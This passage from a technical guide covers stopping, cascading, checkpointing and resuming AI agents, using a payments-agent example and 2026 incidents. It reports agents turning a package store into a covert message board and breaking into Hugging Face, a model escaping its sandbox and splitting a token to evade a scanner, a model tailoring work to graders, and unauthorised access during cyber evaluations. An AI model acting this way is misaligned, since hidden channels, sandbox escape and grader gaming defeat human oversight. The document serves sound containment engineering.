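An expiring permission, which engineers call a lease, avoids this delay. Every agent must hold a lease that lasts 15 seconds and keep renewing it with one central service. The bank connection refuses any call without a valid lease. To stop a group of agents, the company tells the central service to refuse their renewals. Each agent can then continue for at most 15 seconds, whether it is the coordinator or a sub-agent 10 levels down.

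The table compares the longest delays. The last column assumes that the payments agent is at the third level and keeps paying out £40 a second until the stop reaches it.

| Method | One level | Three levels | Ten levels | Paid out at the third level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each level polls the one above every 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 200 seconds | £2,400 |
| Every agent polls one central point every 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | £800 |
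| 15-second permission, renewed centrally | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | 15 seconds | £600 |

Actions already in progress add to the delay. If a call to the bank takes up to 15 seconds, a payment that the agent sends just before its permission expires could go through 30 seconds after the order to stop.

Contacting every agent directly accounts for most of the time saved. An expiring permission works even if an agent ignores the stop order, crashes or loses its connection, but only if the tool or a gateway checks the expiry time. The agent must also be unable to extend its own permission or issue one to a sub-agent.

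However, every agent now depends on the central service. If agents renew every 5 seconds, a permission always has at least 10 seconds left, so healthy agents begin to stop when the service has been down for a little over 10 seconds. Longer permissions would let agents run through longer outages but would slow down every stop. Renewals also create traffic. At one renewal every 5 seconds, 1,200 agents would send 240 requests a second.

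### The Hugging Face incident

A register can list only the links someone expected. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 communicated through a channel nobody had planned. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company intended its agents to be isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings, and let them delegate work only for some tasks.

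The agents nevertheless turned an internal store of software packages into a message board. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, and a register of parents and sub-agents would have shown no link between most of them.

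OpenAI's technical report gives the dates on which the company noticed and contained the activity.

| Date in 2026 | Detection or response |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the board; on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI took the package store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
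| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations; agents had a new message board by the next day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, which OpenAI had not yet linked to its own agents |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | A monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity |
| 19 July, 17:37 UTC | Staff began to stop the active runs and disable the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the activity to the break-in, finished blocking new runs and cut network access |
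| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of research models involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI found and shut down another version from the same family |

In its response on 5 July, OpenAI overlooked the shared store's role in connecting the agents. It rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and then restarted the evaluations. The managers in charge did not know how significant the message board was, even though another team had seen it in May. Cleaning up a shared resource is not enough if the agents that misused it can come back and do it again.

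On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs. During that time, the agents read 956 stored secrets and created an administrator account. Most of the delay came from staff investigating what the alert meant, so it does not show that OpenAI's stop mechanism was slow.

The staff then cleaned up after the agents by ending six groups of containers the agents had created, disabling 311 sections of the package store that had carried messages, and removing 22 administrator accounts. This was necessary because other agents can use what a stopped agent leaves behind. Also on 19 July, agents running on a different model had found access keys from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access.

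OpenAI traced the attack using saved evidence. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had seen the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's package store. Connecting the two incidents could have taken longer if OpenAI had deleted everything.

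OpenAI could not follow links from one agent to the next, so it stopped agents by what they had in common. It blocked the evaluation, initially denied network access to all work in that research environment, and shut down everything that used the affected family of models. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. Stopping agents this way is sensible when the links are unknown, but it depends on a complete list of what is running. OpenAI had overlooked the version it found on 29 July, which had little traffic.

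OpenAI says it is building tools that can halt evaluations by type of work, type of agent or task. It is also working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation if staff do not respond quickly to an alert. According to OpenAI, the monitoring it now uses would have caught the activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI designed that monitoring with knowledge of the incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well it would detect a different kind of attack.

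The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident on 28 July, which it reports containing within roughly an hour of discovery. In 10 of its 122 runs of one cyber security challenge, an agent acted without authorisation against real people or organisations. The comparison with OpenAI is inexact because AISI's hour runs from discovery to containment, while OpenAI's five and a half hours run from the first alert to the start of the stop. AISI also had far less to trace, because all of its runs belonged to a single evaluation.

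### Cutting agents off from the model

The NCSC's advice from August 2026 offers another way to stop agents whose links are unknown. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates it to 20 August and describes it as interim, with formal guidance to follow. The NCSC wrote it after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised.

Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC says organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on agents immediately. Ending an agent's process may not be enough, so organisations also need controls that quickly restrict network access and disconnect agents from the servers that run the model. Without a model, an agent cannot choose its next action, no matter who started it or who it has been exchanging messages with.

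For the purchasing company, this would mean blocking traffic to the model provider or revoking the keys its agents use there. If each agent has its own key, the company can cut off one agent or all of them. It also has to block any fallback model, or the harness may switch to that model and continue.

As with any halt at the model, actions that the model has already requested can still go ahead. A script that an agent wrote earlier can keep running without a model, and the supplier's agent can keep running because it uses its own model. The company should therefore suspend the bank credential at the same time.

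How easily an operator can cut off an agent depends on what the agent can reach. Heaton lists four levels of network restriction from the NCSC's advice, and the last column of the table below adds what an operator would have to cut at each level.

| Level | What the agent can reach | What the operator has to cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | All traffic from the agent's machine |
| 2 | Destinations on an approved list | The entries for the model and for each tool |
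| 3 | Only the model's service | One connection |
| 4 | Nothing outside the sandbox, which also contains the model | The sandbox itself |

The payments agent has to reach both the bank and the model, so level 2 is the strictest it can use. An agent at level 4 has no outside connection to cut, so blocking the network contains it without stopping it.

Infosecurity Magazine adds that the NCSC recommends keeping agents, their supporting systems and the model's servers separate where possible, which makes it easier to cut one off without switching off the others. Turner also reports that organisations should make their agents' activity easy for outsiders to attribute, for instance by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. A company that receives unwanted traffic from an agent would then know whom to ask to stop it.

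### Stops that spread too far

A cascading stop can also do unnecessary damage by shutting down agents that work properly. Suppose the purchasing company grows to 40 agents that all use one credential for its finance system, and each idle agent costs £250 an hour. If 4 agents are faulty and the company revokes the credential, all 40 stop, which costs £10,000 an hour. With separate credentials, the company could stop only the faulty agents, at £1,000 an hour. Stopping the other 36 is worth the extra £9,000 an hour only if the company expects that to prevent more than £9,000 an hour in losses.

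Some software spreads failures automatically. An Erlang supervisor by default allows one restart within five seconds. If its processes crash more often than that, it stops them all and shuts itself down, which passes the failure up to the next supervisor. This prevents endless restarts, but one faulty process can take down a whole application.

If each group of agents has its own credentials, queues and memory, stopping one group does not have to mean stopping the others. The company can also limit how far an automatic stop can spread. For instance, software might stop up to 10 agents at once and require a person's approval before stopping more. That limit would be a mistake if an attacker may control the agents, because those still running could cause harm while the software waits for approval.

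Agents that call a stopped agent need a reply they can use. Depending on the request, the harness or a gateway could send one of these:

- a refusal that tells the caller not to retry
- the last known answer with its date, such as yesterday's price from a supplier
- a notice that the request is in a queue and will wait.

Without a clear refusal from the stopped agent, retries can multiply. If a chain of three agents leads to the stopped one, and each agent tries every call three times, a single request can produce 27 calls to the stopped agent. A software circuit breaker prevents this by cutting off calls after repeated failures, waiting, and then letting a test call through to see whether the agent is back.

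A fallback reply must never approve something by default. If the payments agent asks another agent whether an invoice is genuine and gets no answer, it should hold the payment. An old answer can also be wrong, and how much that matters depends on its use. Yesterday's price is fine for a rough comparison, but the contracts agent should not put it in an agreement.

### When to cascade and when to isolate

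The company can apply the earlier rule, *p* × *L* > *C*, to each dependent agent separately. Suppose it finds that the coordinator has been working from false supplier details, and it thinks each sub-agent has a 10% chance of having acted on them. The contracts agent could still cause £15,000 of avoidable losses, for an expected loss of £1,500. Stopping it costs £500, so the company should stop it. The quotes agent could cause only £200, for an expected loss of £20, and stopping it costs £300, so the company can let it keep collecting prices.

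Cascading the stop is better when a sub-agent takes instructions from the stopped agent, has its permissions, or cannot do anything useful without it. Cascading is also safer when an attacker may control the parent, because anything the parent sent to its sub-agents could be part of the attack. Isolating the stopped agent is better when other agents only call it, can keep working with a refusal or an old answer, and have their own credentials.

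If nobody knows how the agents are connected, the company should stop everything that shares the suspect model, task or credential, and release agents as it rules them out. That will interrupt some sound work. An up-to-date register of how the agents are connected can shorten the interruption, and regular drills can help test whether the register is accurate.

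## Resuming on a schedule

The simplest way to end a pause is to schedule the restart. If the purchasing company pauses the payments agent at 21:55 for the bank's maintenance, it can set the agent to resume at 23:00, and nobody has to remember to restart it. But the agent will resume at 23:00 even if the bank is not ready. A timer would also restart an agent with an unrepaired fault.

### What to save at the pause

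| What to save | For the payments agent |
|---|---|
| Task state | Which invoices it has paid, and which it has taken from the queue |
| Pending actions | Payments the bank has not confirmed, and approvals still outstanding |
| Permissions | The accounts and tools it could use, and what remained of its spending limit |
| Reason | Bank maintenance, a run of errors or suspected fraud |
| Resume time | The date, time and time zone, and who chose them |
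| Versions | The model and the instructions in use |

Operators can easily leave out the reason for a pause. According to Temporal's documentation, its command for pausing a schedule records "(no reason provided)" if the operator gives none. The company needs the reason later to decide whether a timer should end the pause, so it should not allow a timed resume unless the operator gave a reason.

The time zone matters because local clocks change. In Britain, 01:30 happens twice on the night the clocks go back. For reasons like this, Temporal's *Schedule* recommends setting times in UTC, which has no clock changes. Some products store the resume time with the pause. ServiceNow's *Workflow Pause Utility*, a tool for an older ServiceNow release, lets an operator set a date and time for paused workflows to resume, or resume them individually by hand.

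Permissions saved in a checkpoint should serve only as a record. If the company revoked the agent's bank access during the pause, restoring the checkpoint must not bring that access back. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system that compares the saved permissions with those currently in force. A copy started from the checkpoint gets only the permissions that appear in both sets and that its task allows.

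### Continuing from a checkpoint

Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026) explains how one durable-execution engine resumes work from its journal of completed steps and their results. If the payments agent has read an invoice and matched it to an order when the pause begins, the journal already contains both steps.

1. The engine starts the agent's code again.
2. When the code asks to read the invoice, the engine returns the saved result without reading it again.
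3. It does the same for the match with the order.
4. The payment has no entry in the journal, so the engine carries it out and records the result.

Restate also lets an operator restart a finished run from a chosen step. In its example, three human reviewers approve an insurance claim, and then the run fails because of a bug in a currency conversion. After fixing the bug, the operator restarts the run just before the conversion, so the reviewers do not have to approve the claim again.

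Other systems save a snapshot of the agent's state instead of replaying a journal. Helix Agents' *Interrupt and Resume* describes a framework that loads the last checkpoint, deletes any messages added after it and discards unfinished changes. Deleting the messages prevents them from appearing twice when the agent repeats the step.

Neither method can undo a payment that the bank made just before the pause and the agent never recorded. AWS's *AGENTREL03-BP03 Implement comprehensive state management and checkpoint-based recovery* therefore advises developers to make every step idempotent (having the same effect whether it runs once or five times) before they add checkpoints. The invoice number can again identify repeats if the bank rejects a second payment with the same number. Zhang's system marks an action as "unknown" if it was sent without a confirmed result. The system does not treat the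 action as failed or resend it without checking, but it can request a receipt from the outside service if the service offers one.

AWS also recommends letting old checkpoints expire to save storage. The expiry period has to be longer than the longest pause, or the agent will have nothing to resume from.

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five frameworks resume work and found that no two behaved alike. LangGraph did not redo finished tasks after a planned interruption, though it does rerun the interrupted step. After a crash, it redid finished tasks too. An agent that a company terminates may therefore resume differently from one it pauses.

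If a timer goes off just as a manager clicks "resume", the run may resume twice. Khan had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at once. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process carried out the waiting action, and in the other four, at least 93% did. With two processes on separate machines, the action happened twice in all 10 runs. Khan's fix requires each process to claim the resume in a shared database first, so that one proceeds and the others are refused. Helix Agents uses a similar check.

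### What goes stale during a pause

Parts of the system around an agent can stay active while it is paused. According to Temporal's *Workflow Pause*, timers and time limits keep running while a workflow is paused, and actions already under way can finish, though Temporal gives no signal when the last one has. Messages and cancel orders wait until the workflow resumes, but an order to terminate takes effect at once. When it resumes, the workflow may therefore have to handle expired timers, waiting messages and a cancel order all at once.

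What the agent knew before the pause may also be out of date.

| What may be stale | Example | Check on waking |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A supplier has withdrawn an invoice | Reload each invoice before paying it |
| Prices | A quote expired at midnight | Request a new quote |
| Credentials | The bank key has expired, or someone has revoked it | Request a new key, and stay paused if the bank refuses |
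| Instructions | The company has lowered the amount that needs approval | Load the current instructions |
| Model version | The provider has replaced the model | Compare it with the saved version, and test the agent if they differ |
| Approvals | A manager approved a price that has since changed | Ask again if the details differ |

A scheduled task can run on a different model without anyone intending it. Anthropic warns that when its desktop app opens and starts a missed task, the task can run on the account's default model instead of the one the organisation's administrator chose.

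Models are also poor at judging when information has gone stale. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested 18 models on conversations in which varying amounts of time had passed before the last question. The model could answer from what it already knew or call a tool to check again, and people had judged which was better in each case. Each model's score was the average of how often it checked when checking was better and how often it answered directly when that was better, so random guessing scores 50%.

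The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and no model scored above 65% even with a timestamp on every message. Telling the models to be aware of elapsed time made little or no difference. Detailed rules with examples helped a few advanced models, and extra training helped the smaller models that the researchers could modify.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but *Words to World* (2026) suggests that timing is still difficult. It tested agents that controlled simulated physical environments, and 15 tasks had requirements about time, such as running a device for a set period. Claude Code with Opus 5 met all the time requirements on 10 of these tasks, and OpenAI's Codex did so on 8 with either Astra or Sol. The tasks do not test whether an agent notices stale information after a pause, so these scores are not comparable with the older models' scores. Still,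 it is safer for the harness to work out how long the pause lasted and refresh the data than to rely on the model to do so.

### Checks before the first action

The harness can run these checks while the agent is still unable to act:

1. **Check the order to resume.** Confirm that the time has come, that nobody has extended the pause, and that no other stop order applies.
2. **Claim the resume,** so that a second copy cannot start.
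3. **Verify the checkpoint.** Compare the restored state with the record made at the pause.
4. **Settle pending actions.** Ask the bank what happened to each unconfirmed payment.
5. **Rebuild permissions** from those in force now, and get new credentials.
6. **Refresh** data, prices and instructions, and check the model version.
7. **Make a harmless test call,** such as asking the bank for the account balance.

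If any check fails, the agent should stay paused and the harness should alert someone.

Step 3 is worthwhile because a framework can save a faulty record without reporting an error. Khan found that LangGraph stored data that broke the workflow's own format rules, and sometimes the fault would have gone unnoticed until something tried to use the data. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, restores saved state more strictly. Its software compares tool outputs, database values and hashes (short codes that change if the data changes) with the saved record, and lets the model act only if they match.

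Even after the checks pass, the payments agent should recheck each invoice just before paying it, because an invoice that was valid at 23:00 may not be valid when the agent reaches it 40 minutes later. Zhang's design likewise rechecks permissions and other changeable facts when each action is about to leave the system.

### Four kinds of timer

| Timer | When the agent resumes | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
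| Fixed end time | At a set time, such as 23:00 | Planned maintenance |
| Recurring window | Whenever the window opens, such as 08:00 on weekdays | Work that needs staff on duty |
| Increasing waits | After a delay that grows with each failure | Brief faults in an outside service |
| Circuit breaker | When a test call succeeds | Outages of unknown length |

A fixed end time is a guess about when the cause of the pause will end. If the bank's maintenance overruns, the test call will fail and the agent will stay paused. It will then need another timer or a person to resume it.

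A recurring window can ensure that someone is available when the agent restarts, since an unattended agent may get stuck. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Cowork* notes that a scheduled task using a tool that always requires approval may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. Windows also need a list of exceptions. Temporal can exclude holidays, but the company using it has to supply the dates.

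With increasing waits, the harness roughly doubles the longest possible delay after each failure and picks a random delay below it. The usual formula for the wait after failure number *n* is

wait = random time between 0 and min(*c*, *b* × 2^(*n* − 1))

where *b* is the first limit and *c* is the highest limit allowed. If *b* is 30 seconds and *c* is 10 minutes, the limits are 30 seconds, then 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 minutes. The random element stops agents that failed together from all returning together. If 40 agents pick delays of up to 8 minutes, the bank receives about 5 calls a minute instead of 40 at once.

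AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends this method for temporary faults, but not for errors that will recur however long the agent waits, such as invalid input or a refused permission. The distinction is especially important after a stop, because if the bank refuses the agent's credential, someone may have suspended it on purpose, and the harness should not keep retrying. AWS also advises capping retries across all runs as well as within each one.

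### A circuit breaker opening and closing

The circuit breaker described earlier has three states. It is closed while calls go through, open while it refuses them, and half-open while it waits for the result of a test call. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes; otherwise it opens again. Some agent frameworks have breakers built in, such as AgenticGoKit, which includes them for model providers and tools.

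In AWS's example settings for agents, the circuit breaker opens when 50% of calls fail within 60 seconds or when 5 calls in a row time out, and it tests the service every 30 seconds. AWS calls the breaker's states "healthy", "degraded" and "open", and has no separate name for half-open.

Suppose the payments agent makes one payment every 10 seconds and the bank starts rejecting them at 14:00.

| Time | Event | State of the breaker |
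|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The bank rejects a payment | Closed |
| 14:00:20 | The bank rejects a third payment, so 3 of the last 6 have failed | Opens |
| 14:00:50 | A test call fails | Half-open, then open |
| 14:01:20 | A test call fails | Half-open, then open |
| 14:01:50 | A test call fails | Half-open, then open |
| 14:02:00 | The bank recovers | Open |
| 14:02:20 | A test call succeeds | Half-open, then closed |

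The agent resumes automatically 20 seconds after the bank recovers. By then, 15 invoices are waiting: the 3 that the bank rejected and 12 that arrived while the breaker was open.

These settings would need adjusting for a slower agent. At 1 payment a minute, a single failure can be 100% of the calls in the window, so the breaker should also require a minimum number of calls. If the bank hangs instead of rejecting payments, an agent that makes one call at a time, with a 15-second limit on each, takes 75 seconds to reach 5 timeouts.

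The breaker's main weakness is that it tests the bank but not the agent. If the payments agent starts paying false invoices, every call to the bank succeeds and the breaker stays closed. If someone opens the breaker by hand to stop the false payments, the next successful test call could close it again. For misbehaviour, the company needs a separate stop that the breaker cannot lift.

### Missed runs

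Scheduled work that came due during a pause can be skipped, run once or run in full. CueAPI's *Catch-up Policy* describes all three options for its scheduling service. By default, the service runs a missed job once, however many times the job came due, which avoids a flood of runs when the system returns. The document recommends skipping missed runs of jobs such as status checks, where old results are useless.

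The purchasing company could use each option for a different job.

| Job | After a pause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report the length of the queue every hour | Skip missed runs | The old figures no longer matter |
| Collect suppliers' prices every night | Run once | One run gets the latest prices |
| Pay each invoice | Run all | Every supplier is still owed money |

Temporal treats a deliberate pause differently from an outage. Pausing a schedule stops new runs but does not affect runs that have already started. To make up the missed runs, an operator must request a "backfill" for the period. After an outage of Temporal itself, the schedule automatically catches up on any run within its catch-up window. The minimum window is ten seconds. The default is one year, so an hourly job would have 72 runs to catch up on after a three-day outage.

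Whether all 72 run depends on a separate setting for what happens when a run comes due while an earlier one is still going.

| Temporal setting | What happens to the new run |
|---|---|
| Skip (the default) | It does not start |
| BufferOne | It waits, but only one run can wait at a time |
| BufferAll | It joins a queue, and the runs go one after another |
| CancelOther | It starts once the earlier run has cancelled and cleaned up |
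| TerminateOther | It starts after Temporal has ended the earlier run by force |
| AllowAll | It starts at once, alongside the earlier run |

BufferAll is the safest choice for payments, because AllowAll could let two runs take the same invoice and TerminateOther could interrupt a payment before the agent records it. A paused run still counts as running, so if the company pauses one run to investigate it but leaves the schedule on, the default setting skips every later run until someone resumes the paused one. Temporal advises pausing the schedule as well.

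Some other products discard work. Hatchet lets the operator queue or drop scheduled runs during a pause, according to its *Pausing Workflows*. It cancels queued runs after a time limit (24 hours by default in the dashboard), and they stay cancelled when the pause ends. With that default, a pause from Friday evening to Monday morning would lose every queued run that came due before Sunday morning.

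Anthropic's desktop app checks the past seven days for missed runs and starts one run for the most recent one. Snowflake's *Scheduled tasks* describes the same approach for Snowflake's coding agent. Anthropic notes that a task scheduled for 09:00 may therefore run at 23:00, and suggests adding a rule to the prompt, such as skipping a review if it is after 17:00. The harness should enforce that rule for any consequential task.

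### Clearing the backlog

Work that arrives during a pause can take longer to clear than the pause itself lasted. If work arrives at *a* items a minute during a pause of *d* minutes, and the agent can then handle *c* items a minute, the time to clear the backlog is

*a* × *d* / (*c* − *a*)

After a 30-minute halt, 180 payments are waiting. The payments agent can make up to 10 payments a minute, but 6 new invoices arrive each minute, so the backlog shrinks by only 4 a minute and takes 45 minutes to clear. At a capacity of 7 a minute, clearing it would take three hours, and at 6 the agent would never catch up.

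An agent that is catching up is also more dangerous than usual. At 10 payments a minute, the payments agent pays out £4,000 a minute instead of £2,400, just when the company is least sure that it works. A rate limiter can make this worse if its token bucket fills during the pause, because the agent can then start with a burst of payments. The company should start with an empty bucket and pay the most urgent invoices first. If it wants to keep the agent at its normal speed of 6 payments a minute, it will need staff or spare capacity for the 180 waiting invoices.

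### Timed halts in stock markets

Stock exchanges have long used pauses with a fixed end. Under rules that took effect in 2013, US exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies at or after 15:25 New York time. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. Falls of 7% halted trading four times in March 2020. A separate rule pauses trading in individual shares for five minutes when their prices move too sharply.

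These pauses may not calm traders. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), Hautsch and Horvath used Nasdaq order data to study pauses in individual shares. They found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause. The pauses helped prices reflect new information, but trading was more volatile afterwards, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened.

Much of this does not apply to agents. Traders can use a halt to read the news and change their orders, but a paused agent does not reconsider anything and resumes with the same fault. An agent is also unlikely to rush before a pause unless it knows the schedule and has a reason to finish first. People may rush, though. If suppliers know that payments stop at 21:55, some will probably submit invoices just before then.

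When a stock market falls moderately, trading pauses briefly and then reopens automatically, but a severe fall closes the market for the day. A company can likewise let a timer end a minor pause of its AI agents, but not a serious one.

### When the timer runs out

The best argument for a timer is that people forget to restart agents. If nobody restarts the payments agent for ten hours, 3,600 invoices will be waiting, and they will take 15 hours to clear. A known end also makes a pause easier to order, because the person ordering it does not have to worry about leaving the company unable to pay its suppliers.

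The argument against resuming on a timer is that waiting fixes only faults that go away on their own. Maintenance ends, and an overloaded service usually recovers, but a bad prompt or a stolen credential will be just as harmful when the timer ends as it was when the agent stopped. OpenAI's agents had a new message board by the day after the company resumed its cyber evaluations in July. People decided to resume those evaluations, but resuming them on a timer would have been the same mistake.

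The rule *p* × *L* > *C* can help here too. Now *p* is the chance that the fault is still there, *L* is what a faulty restart would lose, and *C* is the cost of keeping the agent paused until someone can look at it. The table uses invented probabilities, with *L* set at £20,000 and *C* at £1,000.

| Reason for the pause | Chance that the fault remains | Expected loss from resuming | Cheaper choice |
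|---|---|---|---|
| Bank maintenance | 1% | £200 | Resume |
| Unexplained errors | 10% | £2,000 | Stay paused |
| Suspected fraud | 30% | £6,000 | Stay paused |

A company can also send a warning before the timer runs out and resume only if nobody objects. If the recipient would catch 80% of faulty restarts, the expected loss in the second row falls to £400, and resuming becomes cheaper. If the warning arrives at 03:00 and nobody reads it, the expected loss is still £2,000. The company should therefore treat silence as consent only if someone on duty has opened the warning.

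The most cautious default is to keep the agent halted after the timer runs out, until a person lifts the halt. Temporal has a similar setting, which pauses a schedule when one of its runs fails or times out. Everyone may forget about the halt, so the timer should also alert a named person, and then a deputy if that person does not reply.

The company could choose between the three defaults as follows:

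- **Automatic resume** is suitable when the cause ends by itself and a test can confirm that it has ended, the agent passes its checks, and fixed limits cap the worst loss. It should not repeat indefinitely. If the agent has to pause again for the same reason soon after resuming, the next pause should wait for a person.
- **Resume unless someone objects** is suitable when the cause is probably gone but no automatic test can confirm it. Someone who understands the agent must be on duty, with enough time and information to object. If nobody opens the warning, the pause should continue.
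- **Expiry into a longer halt** is suitable when the cause is unknown, an attacker may be involved, or one wrong action could do serious harm. The work must be able to wait, or staff must be able to do the urgent part by hand.

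## Restarting in stages when evidence allows

If a timer cannot safely end a halt, someone has to decide when the agent is ready to resume work. In a staged restart, the agent returns to service in steps, and each step requires specified evidence. This is slower than a timer and takes more staff time, but it can catch a fault that waiting would not have fixed.

### Six steps back to full service

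Suppose the payments agent has paid three invoices into bank accounts that a fraudster supplied by email. The company halts the agent and plans how to restart it.

| Step | Evidence needed | Who signs it off |
|---|---|---|
| Name the fault | Logs that explain the failure, and a test that reproduces it | The engineer who investigated |
| Fix it | A record of everything that changed | A second engineer |
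| Test the fix | The old version fails the test, the new one passes, and ordinary invoices still go through | Someone outside the repair team |
| Restore a small share of the work | The test results, and proof that the stop control and spending cap work | The finance manager |
| Watch | An agreed number of checked payments without a repeat of the fault | The staff who check the payments |
| Widen or withdraw | Results that meet, or miss, limits set before the restart | The finance manager to widen; anyone on duty to withdraw |

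A wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong fix. A company that blames one fraudulent email will block the sender and restart an agent that still accepts new bank details from anyone who writes in. If the company instead recognizes that a check was missing, it can have the harness hold every payment to a changed account until staff have phoned the supplier on a number they already had.

The company should test the fix on a copy of the system with a simulated bank. The old version has to fail in this test, or the test isn't reproducing the fault. A fix in the harness needs few replays, because ordinary software does the same thing each time, but a change to the model's instructions needs more. If the old version paid the fraudster in 30% of replays, an agent with the same weakness would pass five replays in a row about 17% of the time, and ten in a row about 3% of the time.

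Sometimes the best repair is to return to a checkpoint saved before the fault appeared. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes doing this in February 2026 during Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a scoring program rewards success. The model had begun tailoring its work to its graders, for instance by writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from an earlier checkpoint and changed the practice tasks so that the model would not learn the habit again.

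In April, Anthropic froze changes to its RL environments, the sets of practice tasks and their scoring, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and let each one back only after someone had repaired it and it had passed a new review. Sign-off remained a weak point, as Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training longer.

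### How long to watch

A trial without errors can only put a ceiling on the error rate. If staff check *n* payments and find none wrong, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below

3 / *n*

If the payments agent makes 300 payments without an error, its error rate is probably below 1%. A trial of 300 payments takes 8 hours and 20 minutes if the agent handles a tenth of the invoices, or 0.6 a minute. Another 2,700 invoices arrive in that time, and staff have to pay them by hand or leave them waiting. Giving the agent half of the invoices would cut the trial to 1 hour and 40 minutes but put five times as much money at risk each minute.

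Even an error rate of 1% would cost £1,440 an hour at full speed. The company would need 3,000 correct payments to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 0.1%, so it may prefer to increase the agent's share of the work in several steps and keep checking for errors.

The formula assumes that the trial invoices resemble the rest. If the agent sensibly starts with small invoices from familiar suppliers for safety, a clean trial is weak evidence about large invoices from new suppliers. The company should add those at a later step and count them separately. It should also decide before the trial what would end it. Another payment to an unverified account should halt the agent, while a misread invoice number might only delay the next step.

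### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic halted and restarted parts of their work on AI models. These decisions were bigger than restarting a payments agent, but several followed similar steps.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often looked for a way around. In one evaluation, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, although the benchmark's instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour, the model found a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results to GitHub. On another task, a scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token, so the model split the token in two and rejoined the halves while its program ran.

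OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from these failures and trained the model to remember its instructions during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews a whole run instead of single actions. The monitor can pause a session and prompt the user to examine it.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on its machine, which had no effect only because it timed out. An outside reviewer might have rated that action as more severe. OpenAI gave no counts, and it acknowledges that the model does not always repeat the same action in a replay.

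OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. It had not yet expanded access.

### OpenAI's summer pause in training

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided one workload at a time what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

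The company used the pause to look for weaknesses in its research environments by attacking them, to strengthen the environments' isolation, and to extend its monitoring. Some work resumed much later than the rest. Forkast quotes Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, as saying in August that things were "very far from everything running back to normal".

OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer, while smaller runs provided more evidence about how its models behaved. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. This was in effect a staged restart, because OpenAI used small runs to decide whether the large one was safe, but the company did not say what results the small runs had to produce.

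OpenAI published one test modelled on the original failure as part of its case for releasing Astra. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the break-in and planted tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of shortcut in a simulated setting.

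### Anthropic's evaluations and training environments

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during three cyber evaluations. An evaluation partner had built the test environment, which was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own evaluations. It also paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

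Each kind of work had its own conditions for returning.

| Paused work | What Anthropic required | Status on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cyber evaluations | Software that blocks escape attempts and ends the task; stronger isolation for high-risk sandboxes | Running again |
| Outside cyber evaluations | A set of safety practices for the partner | Running again |
| Higher-risk RL environments | Similar blocking software, adapted for training | Most RL running; some environments awaiting manual review or updated software |

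Under the practices for partners, the partner should rehearse before an evaluation by having the model try to escape from the sandbox, with no internet connection and with orders to stop and report if it succeeds. The partner should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for a solution outside the task's limits.

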